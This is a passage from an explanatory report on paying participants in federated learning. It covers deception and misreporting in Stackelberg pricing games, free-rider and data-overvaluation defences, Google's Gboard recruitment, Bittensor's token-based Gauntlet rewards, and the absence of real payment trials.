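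The rangers can prevent this by tilting the even split very slightly towards area 1, so that a real type B attacks area 2. A type-A poacher imitating type B would then have to attack area 2 as well, and would lose by doing so. This raises the rangers' average utility over both types from 0 to about 0.25. A contract menu similarly makes pretending unprofitable.

Computing the leader's best policy of this kind is intractable in general, even approximately. It becomes tractable if the leader can randomise over outcomes and chooses only among policies that make honesty every type's best choice. In randomly generated games, Gan and colleagues found that a leader who ignored deception usually did almost as well as one facing honest followers, although the loss grew with the number of possible types.

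Those followers can only imitate types on a fixed list, but in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) the follower can imitate any preferences. In the paper's example, the leader must give up some of its own utility to get the follower to choose a particular action. If the follower's alternative is worth 0.1, the follower gets 0.1 and the leader keeps 0.9. If the follower behaves as if the alternative were worth 1, the follower gets 1 and the leader gets nothing.

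Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always efficiently compute the best way to deceive the leader. When the leader learns only from the follower's responses, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least the payoff it could guarantee itself whatever the follower does.

### Imitation under a shared reward and a unit price

The two-participant example shows how imitation could affect a pricing game. The figures here come from the formulas for that example, not from a published experiment. Suppose the participant with a unit cost of 1.5 always behaves as if its cost were 0.5, and the other participant and the server respond as if this behaviour were genuine.

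| | Honest behaviour | Imitating a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Server's total payment | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| Cheaper participant's contribution | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| Costlier participant's contribution | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Cheaper participant's utility | 2.38 | 3.26 |
| Costlier participant's utility | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Server's utility | 1.48 | 2.49 |

The imitator gains 0.88. About 0.29 of this comes from discouraging its competitor, which the imitator would gain even if the payment stayed at 4.5. The other 0.59 comes from the server raising the payment because data now looks cheaper.

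The server gains too, and total surplus rises from 4.19 to 5.81. Gan and colleagues also point out that a follower's deception can help the leader. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating, and both do better than if the follower had been honest.

The imitator would gain more by pretending to have an even lower cost. Its utility approaches 3.75 as the imitated cost approaches zero and the other participant drops out. The participant with a cost of 4 would do best to pretend its cost is about 4.21, but this raises its utility by less than 1%.

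Under a unit-price rule, the cheaper participant wants to look expensive instead. If it refuses every price below 3.87, a server that learns from refusals will eventually buy what it would if the participants set the prices. The participant then gets 3.75 instead of nothing and the server keeps only 3.36, so the follower in effect becomes the leader.

The server can remove the reason to lie by making the payment independent of what the participant claims. *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* (2024) uses this principle to choose which participants communicate in each round. In its experiments, a participant gained nothing by overstating its cost and lost by understating it.

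In the two-participant example, the server could ask both participants for their costs and buy from the cheaper one at the other's stated cost of 4. It would buy 1.5 units and get 3.16, slightly less than the 3.36 it gets when the participant manipulates it. Getting honest reports is expensive here because the two costs are so far apart. If the other participant's cost were 1.6, the server would pay only 1.6 per unit.

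### Slowing down the server's learning

An imitator accepts less in the current round only because it expects to gain in later ones. At a payment of 5.5, it gets 3.26 by imitating and could get 3.59 by going back to its true best response.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use this to limit manipulation. They assume that the follower gives each later round γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the leader waits D rounds before using what it has observed, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, everything the follower could gain from misleading it is worth at most

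γᴰ/(1 − γ)

The follower will therefore not sacrifice more than this amount now. To keep the sacrifice below ε, it is enough to wait

D = (1/(1 − γ))·ln(1/(ε·(1 − γ)))

rounds, rounded up. With ε = 0.01, the delay is 11 rounds for γ = 0.5, 70 for γ = 0.9 and 922 for γ = 0.99. A training run of 25 rounds, like the one in *Carpe Diem*'s simulation, would be over before a server could learn anything from participants with γ = 0.9. Delay is more practical for a server that runs many training jobs with the same participants.

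The leader must also tolerate the small distortions that remain. Haghtalab and colleagues show how a seller can do this when a returning buyer has a fixed but unknown value for a good. Such a buyer would like to look uninterested, just as a seller of data would like to look expensive. Reversed for a server buying data, the method works as follows:

1. The server keeps a range that must contain the participant's unit cost, and offers the price in the middle.
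2. If the participant accepts, the server lowers the top of the range, but only to a point a quarter of the range's width above the offer. If the participant refuses, it raises the bottom in the same cautious way. The margin allows for answers that are slightly dishonest.
3. The server then pays a price it already knows to be acceptable for enough rounds to make lying unprofitable, and repeats the procedure with the smaller range.

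Each cautious test removes a quarter of the range instead of half, so the seller needs roughly twice as many tests. The paper proves that the seller's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus a term that depends on the buyer's patience.

These results cover one leader and one follower. Under a shared reward, delay would weaken the incentive to push up the payment, but the imitator would still gain by discouraging its competitor, because that gain does not depend on the server's learning.

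A follower also needs information about the leader's rewards to manipulate the leader. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), a follower that knew these rewards, or could learn about them, did better by manipulating the leader than by giving its best response. When the players lacked this information, standard learning algorithms converged to the Stackelberg equilibrium. In Zhan and colleagues' 2020 simulation, the participants' agents learned while the payment stayed fixed, so they had little chance to discover imitation. Agents trained across many payments might behave differently.

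The server can also exploit participants who learn. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyses followers that favour actions with high average rewards or little data. The leader first rewards one action generously, then switches to a strategy that makes that action a poor choice for the follower. The paper proves that this earns the leader more than the best fixed commitment in games that meet certain conditions. A server could do something similar by paying well in the first rounds and cutting the payment once participants had formed a habit.

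### False reports of data size

Imitators at least do the work they appear to do. In the shared-reward formulas, xₙ is the amount of data on which a participant really trains, but the server normally sees only a reported amount, rₙ. If the server pays according to reports, participant n's utility is

uₙ = τ·rₙ/R − cₙ·xₙ

where R is the sum of the reports. If a false report costs nothing, the participant does best to train on no data and report as much as possible. There is no equilibrium unless something limits the reports. If the server rejects reports above some maximum, both participants in the example report the maximum and receive 2.25 each. The server loses 4.5 and gets no data. A server that foresaw this would offer nothing, so the equilibrium payment of 4.5 depends on honest reporting or some way to check.

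*Solving the Federated Edge Learning Participation Dilemma* (2022) suggests that some devices would understate their data to avoid being chosen, while others would exaggerate theirs to gain access to intermediate models.

A participant may want to distort the model even without payment. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) shows that a participant whose data differ from everyone else's can exaggerate its update to pull the average towards its own data.

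Recent game models still rely on honest reports. In the algorithm from *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026), participants report their chosen amounts of data to the server, which uses these numbers directly as weights. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes truthful reports.

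False reports can make the model less accurate as well as waste the budget. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated training with ten participants per round, one of which claimed three times its real amount of data. If all ten had equal amounts of data, the false claim would raise that participant's weight in the average from 10% to 25%. On CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by 2.58% to 3.79%, depending on the training method.

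Wu and colleagues counter false reports by estimating each participant's real amount of data from its model update. A participant with more data takes more training steps, so its model should move further relative to its average gradient. With this estimate, accuracy was nearly the same as with honest reports. However, the participant supplies some of the numbers used in the estimate. The server compares one of them with values from its own earlier training, but Wu and colleagues do not test a participant that forges these numbers to match its false report.

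Counting training steps also cannot show whether a participant's examples differ from one another. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tests a participant that copies a few examples until its dataset is as large as the others'. The paper's method scores updates without using test data or reported dataset sizes. In groups of five, the scores identified the copier reliably in the middle and later stages of training, but they were less reliable early on and sometimes flagged honest participants. The early unreliability is a problem if, as *Carpe Diem* argues, early contributions matter most.

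### Participants who send fake updates

A free rider can skip training and send a fake update. It can easily make a convincing one by adding the shared model's change over the last round to the current model. The result points in a plausible direction and takes almost no computation to produce.

The server also has the past models, so it can generate the same fake update and look for participants whose updates resemble it. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) combines this check with a comparison among participants. In the main tests, one of ten participants trained honestly for two rounds and then stopped. The method's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. F1 is 1 when a detector finds every free rider and flags nobody else. Older detectors scored close to zero in some settings, partly because a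 few honest rounds can hide later cheating.

False alarms were more of a problem when participants' data differed. An honest participant with unusual data may be especially valuable to the server, but if the server withholds payment by mistake, the participant has trained at a loss and may leave. Chiron, which also excludes lazy and malicious participants, faces the same trade-off between catching cheaters and keeping honest participants. Nakamura assumes that fewer than half of the participants are free riders, so the method would not help if the payment rule made cheating profitable for everyone.

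### Paying for measured contribution

The server could pay for each participant's effect on the model instead of trying to catch cheats. A common measure of this effect is the Shapley value, which *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) defines as a participant's average added value across all possible groups of participants. Someone who adds nothing to any group gets zero. According to *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026), most such schemes need an external test set, which the server may not have.

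In the two-participant example, the cheaper participant's data are worth 4.67 alone, the other's 2.01, and the two together 5.98. The Shapley values are 4.32 and 1.66, so the cheaper participant would get 72% of the reward, almost the same as its 73% share of the data. The two shares differ more when data quality varies.

Participants can also manipulate these scores. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes participants who misreport their data when the server asks for models trained by smaller groups. For example, if the costlier participant secretly uses 0.60 units instead of 0.22 when the server tests its data alone, its share of the total Shapley value rises from 28% to 50%, although the final model is no better. Scores are uncertain even when participants report honestly, because both training and the usual approximations involve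 chance.

In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a test set by paying participants for agreeing with one another. Each participant reports only whether its training raised or lowered each weight in the model. The server measures how often two participants' reports match for the same weight, then subtracts how often they match for unrelated weights.

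For example, suppose increases and decreases are equally common and each honest participant reports the right direction 80% of the time. Two honest participants agree on 68% of the weights, compared with 50% by chance, so their score is 0.18. Someone who answers at random scores 0, and someone who reverses every answer scores −0.18 against an honest partner.

Witt and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns the most if honest participants are in the majority and their answers are better than chance. In tests on language models, free riders received about zero and participants who reversed their answers received strongly negative rewards. But the paper models a free rider as someone who sends a random or empty update. A free rider who copied the shared model's last change might agree with honest updates more often than chance, and so earn something without training.

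The payment per point of agreement must also be high enough to cover training costs. With a score of 0.18 and a training cost of 0.89, as in the two-participant equilibrium, the server would have to pay at least 4.9 per point. It still has to estimate the participants' hidden costs to set that rate.

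## Evidence from physical devices and deployed federated learning

A search found only one experiment, by Luo and colleagues, that combines payments with training on physical devices. It uses the personal prices described earlier, with the server paying each participant according to its probability of joining a round. Google's keyboard and open training networks provide a different kind of evidence, because real owners decide whether their machines take part.

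### The Raspberry Pi experiment

Luo and colleagues used a laptop as the server and 40 Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) as participants, connected over Wi-Fi. Their three datasets contained 22,377 synthetic examples, 14,463 MNIST digits and 35,155 handwritten lower-case letters from EMNIST. They divided each dataset unevenly, so some devices held far more data than others and a device might hold only one kind of digit.

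The experiments compared three ways of spending the same budget: prices calculated for each participant by the proposed method, prices proportional to the size of each participant's dataset, and a single price for everyone. The table gives the average time in seconds to reach a target accuracy.

| Dataset | Personal prices | Prices proportional to data | Single price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 668 | 759 | 871 |
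| MNIST | 411 | 1,096 | 1,767 |
| EMNIST | 1,412 | 1,766 | 2,645 |

Personalized prices reduced the time by 23% to 77% compared with a single price. The saving on MNIST is 69% in the paper's summary but 77% in its table.

These running times include the delays of actual processors and a shared wireless network, but the economic choices were simulated. Luo and colleagues drew the participants' costs at random from an assumed distribution, calculated how often each participant would join at each price, and had the devices join at those rates. No device owner could refuse an offer or demand a higher payment.

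The experiment therefore tests whether one set of participation rates trains a model faster than another, but not whether the prices would produce those rates. It supports using the error bound to choose the rates, which was not guaranteed because the bound is only an approximation. The models were simple, with a convex error function, so this support does not extend to neural networks.

The paper also reports higher profits for participants. On MNIST, their total utility was 77,975 higher with personal prices than with a single price. The server's whole budget was only 40, and the participants' costs would have been about 800 if all of them had joined every round, so nearly all the gain must come from the value that participants are assumed to place on a better model. Luo and colleagues drew those values at random too.

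### Measured energy is not a price

Researchers can measure the energy part of a client's training cost instead of assuming it. *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (2026) does this for three models of Google Pixel phone. The researchers reset the phone's battery log, disconnect the phone from the computer and run the training. The log lists the electric charge used by each process, so they can separate training from everything else on the phone. They then multiply the charge by the battery's voltage to get the energy.

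A server could put this figure into its cost formula, but it would be a poor guide to what an owner wants to be paid. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for even the most demanding training run in the *Moss* tests cost less than half a cent. If an owner refuses to take part for one cent, the reason is probably battery wear, inconvenience or privacy, which a battery log does not measure.

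### How Google's keyboard recruits phones

The best-documented large deployment is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which had over a billion installs in 2018. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, federated learning is on by default and owners can turn it off at any time. Google's published recruitment rules do not include payment.

Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, describe how Gboard trained a model to filter search suggestions. A phone needed at least 2 gigabytes of memory and could take part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network, usually Wi-Fi. The server aimed for 100 phones per round but could start with as few as 80, and at least 80% of those that started had to report back within two minutes.

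Most phones met these conditions at night, so training advanced quickly around midnight and hardly at all around noon. The phones available by day differed from those available at night, which raised the model's measured error during the day. Some of the daytime phones probably had old batteries that needed frequent charging, and many were in or near India, where it was evening and where phones often used American English by default.

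When more phones are available than a round needs, the server picks among them at random. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) explain that tens of thousands of phones may check in during the same period, and the server typically selects a few hundred. It tells the others when to try again. If an owner picks up a phone during training, the phone stops the task.

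Some of the system's privacy protections would make it harder to pay for individual contributions. Phones take part anonymously, but paying them would require identifying them. The server can also use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the sum of many updates, so the value of each update could not be assessed by inspecting it.

Apple and Meta have built similar systems. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a review of large deployments, lists limited control over participation as a shared challenge, because phones train only when local conditions allow.

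### Why available phones did not contribute

Google has since published figures on how many phones this kind of recruitment misses. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report on a Japanese language model that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. During that time, 35.5 million phones met the conditions at least once:

- 8.5 million contributed to the model.
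- 20.5 million never received a task from the server.
- 6.5 million received at least one task but never completed one, because of interruptions such as the owner unplugging the phone.

Each round used 6,500 phones, so the 8.5 million contributors took part more than twice on average while 20.5 million others waited. A higher payment would not have brought in phones that the server never selected. It might have eased the midday shortage of phones, or reduced the interruptions if owners responded by leaving their phones plugged in for longer.

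A system can also reach more phones by loosening its requirements for participation. *Mayfly* (2024), a Google system that collects statistics from phones instead of training models, reached a larger share of devices when it no longer required them to be on Wi-Fi and charging.

In Google's newer training system, each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once. The training then runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor designed to keep data secret even from the server's operator. The data leave the phone, unlike in McMahan and colleagues' method, but Google adopted a broader definition of federated learning in 2024 that permits this. Phone owners can still opt out.

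The new system collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data. Training an English model took three weeks instead of two months, and users typed about as well with the resulting model.

In most pricing games, participants are paid for processor time and repeated uploads. Here the server does nearly all the computing, so payment only has to cover one upload and any privacy risk the owner sees in it.

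Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya write that participation rates "drop significantly" without incentives, but they give no measurements. Gboard enrolls millions of phones without paying their users, so payment is not always necessary. This does not refute the claim about participation rates, because a default setting enrolls people who never thought about it as well as people who agree, and users benefit from the better keyboard model. Firms that run their own edge computers may behave quite differently, since they would notice the cost and could not be enrolled by a default setting on a phone.

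### Networks that pay in tokens

Some open training networks do pay contributors, and anyone with suitable hardware can join. The clearest examples run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays in its own cryptocurrency. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a payment system called Gauntlet, which scores contributions after participants submit them:

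1. Each participant trains on data that the network assigns to it, and uploads its update during a short window.
2. A validator, the party that does the scoring, tests a random sample of updates. For each one, it measures how much a small step in the update's direction lowers the model's error.
3. These scores are noisy, so the validator uses them only to rank the updates, and turns the rankings into a long-term rating.
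4. It also checks whether an update helps more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. A participant who copied someone else's update would usually fail this test.
5. It multiplies the rating by the result of this check, subtracts the lowest participant's score from everyone's, and squares what is left. Rewards are proportional to these squares.

Lidin and colleagues divide the reward in proportion to the square of each participant's score above the lowest. If three participants score 0, 1 and 2 above the lowest, they receive nothing, 20% and 80% of the reward. The squares are meant to encourage someone with ten processors to combine them into one strong participant instead of registering ten weak ones.

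Squaring the scores also changes the game between participants. Suppose that N identical participants have linear costs and their scores are proportional to their contributions. Under the usual condition for a best response, each would spend 2(N − 1)/N² of the total reward. With three participants, each would spend 44% of the reward to receive 33% of it, so at least one would do better to leave. The shared-reward formulas, in which everyone with the same cost takes part, therefore do not apply to Gauntlet. This calculation is only a rough guide, since nobody has measured how scores depend on effort.

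Unlike followers in the pricing games, Gauntlet's participants know the payment rule in advance but not the amount. They learn what their work earned after the validator compares it with others', and the token's value may also change. A false claim about the amount of data earns nothing under this scheme. However, the scheme needs test data, which is easy to get here only because the participants train on public web text.

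There is also no Stackelberg leader in the usual sense. The blockchain issues tokens on a schedule, and its rules divide them among projects. Nobody predicts how participants will respond and then sets the total payment that is best for the model.

### What contributors did

Gauntlet's first published run trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Participants received a program that processed about 400,000 tokens (pieces of text) per round, but they could change it. In the first half of the run, the model improved faster than a comparison model trained conventionally on that amount of data. Lidin and colleagues infer that the rewards led participants to process more data or tune their training.

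This is the closest thing to field evidence that participants respond to payment. The inference is plausible because a simulated participant who doubled its data received a higher rating. But the researchers could not observe how much data each participant used. They also did not repeat the run with lower rewards, and the comparison model used a different training algorithm.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger run in which at least 70 participants helped train a model with 72 billion parameters, and says the model roughly matched Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B on several tests. On average, 24.4 participants were active in each round, and the model used updates from 16.9 of them. The surplus was meant to ensure that a replacement was ready when someone left.

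Participation was nevertheless lower than planned, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule. The run did not test different rewards, so an operator using a pricing model cannot learn from it how many more participants a higher reward would have attracted. Its participants were also far from typical edge devices, since the organisers expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors.

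Payment on Bittensor has not always followed performance closely. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed almost two years of records from all 64 of the network's projects, which cover many tasks besides training. Among the contributors who do the work, the correlation between reward and performance score was about 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation between reward and stake, the tokens a contributor has deposited, was 0.5 to 0.8.

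Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives rewards, but the causation could partly run the other way, because contributors who earn more tokens have more to deposit. Both work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and their data end just before Bittensor changed its reward rules in February 2025. The records still give reason to check whether a network's actual rewards match what its scoring rule is meant to reward.

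### The missing payment trial

A search for user studies of paid participation in federated learning found no trial that offered people different payments. It did find a small unpaid study of *FedFlex* (2025), a system that recommends Netflix programmes. Researchers invited family, friends and acquaintances to train a shared model on their viewing histories. Thirteen people took part over two weeks, and ten finished. Because nobody was paid, the study can't show how people respond to payment. The participants also had personal reasons to help, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how strangers would act.

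Research on incentives rarely involves people. Yashwanth and colleagues study rational participation, and they mark the human-subjects questions on their conference checklist as not applicable. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) had called for laboratory and field experiments on people's privacy preferences that would first make sure participants understood what their devices would send.

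There is little evidence on firms either. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *WallStreetFeds*, observe that researchers have studied how to divide rewards much more than how to pay them out. They propose that participants sell tokens linked to their future rewards, which would help them buy equipment before they earn anything, but this is a design rather than a record of what firms have done.

The search also found no deployed system that sets its payments by solving a Stackelberg game. Such systems may exist, since a company would have little reason to publish the prices in its private contracts.

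An operator could test the existing theory by offering randomly chosen groups of owners different payments and recording who joins and how much they contribute. Under the shared-reward formulas, doubling the total payment should double each active participant's contribution and attract nobody new, a prediction that such a trial could easily contradict. But the trial would have to be much larger than *FedFlex*. Under a unit price, for example, distinguishing a participation rate of 20% from one of 25% would take about 1,100 owners at each price, by the usual statistical standards.
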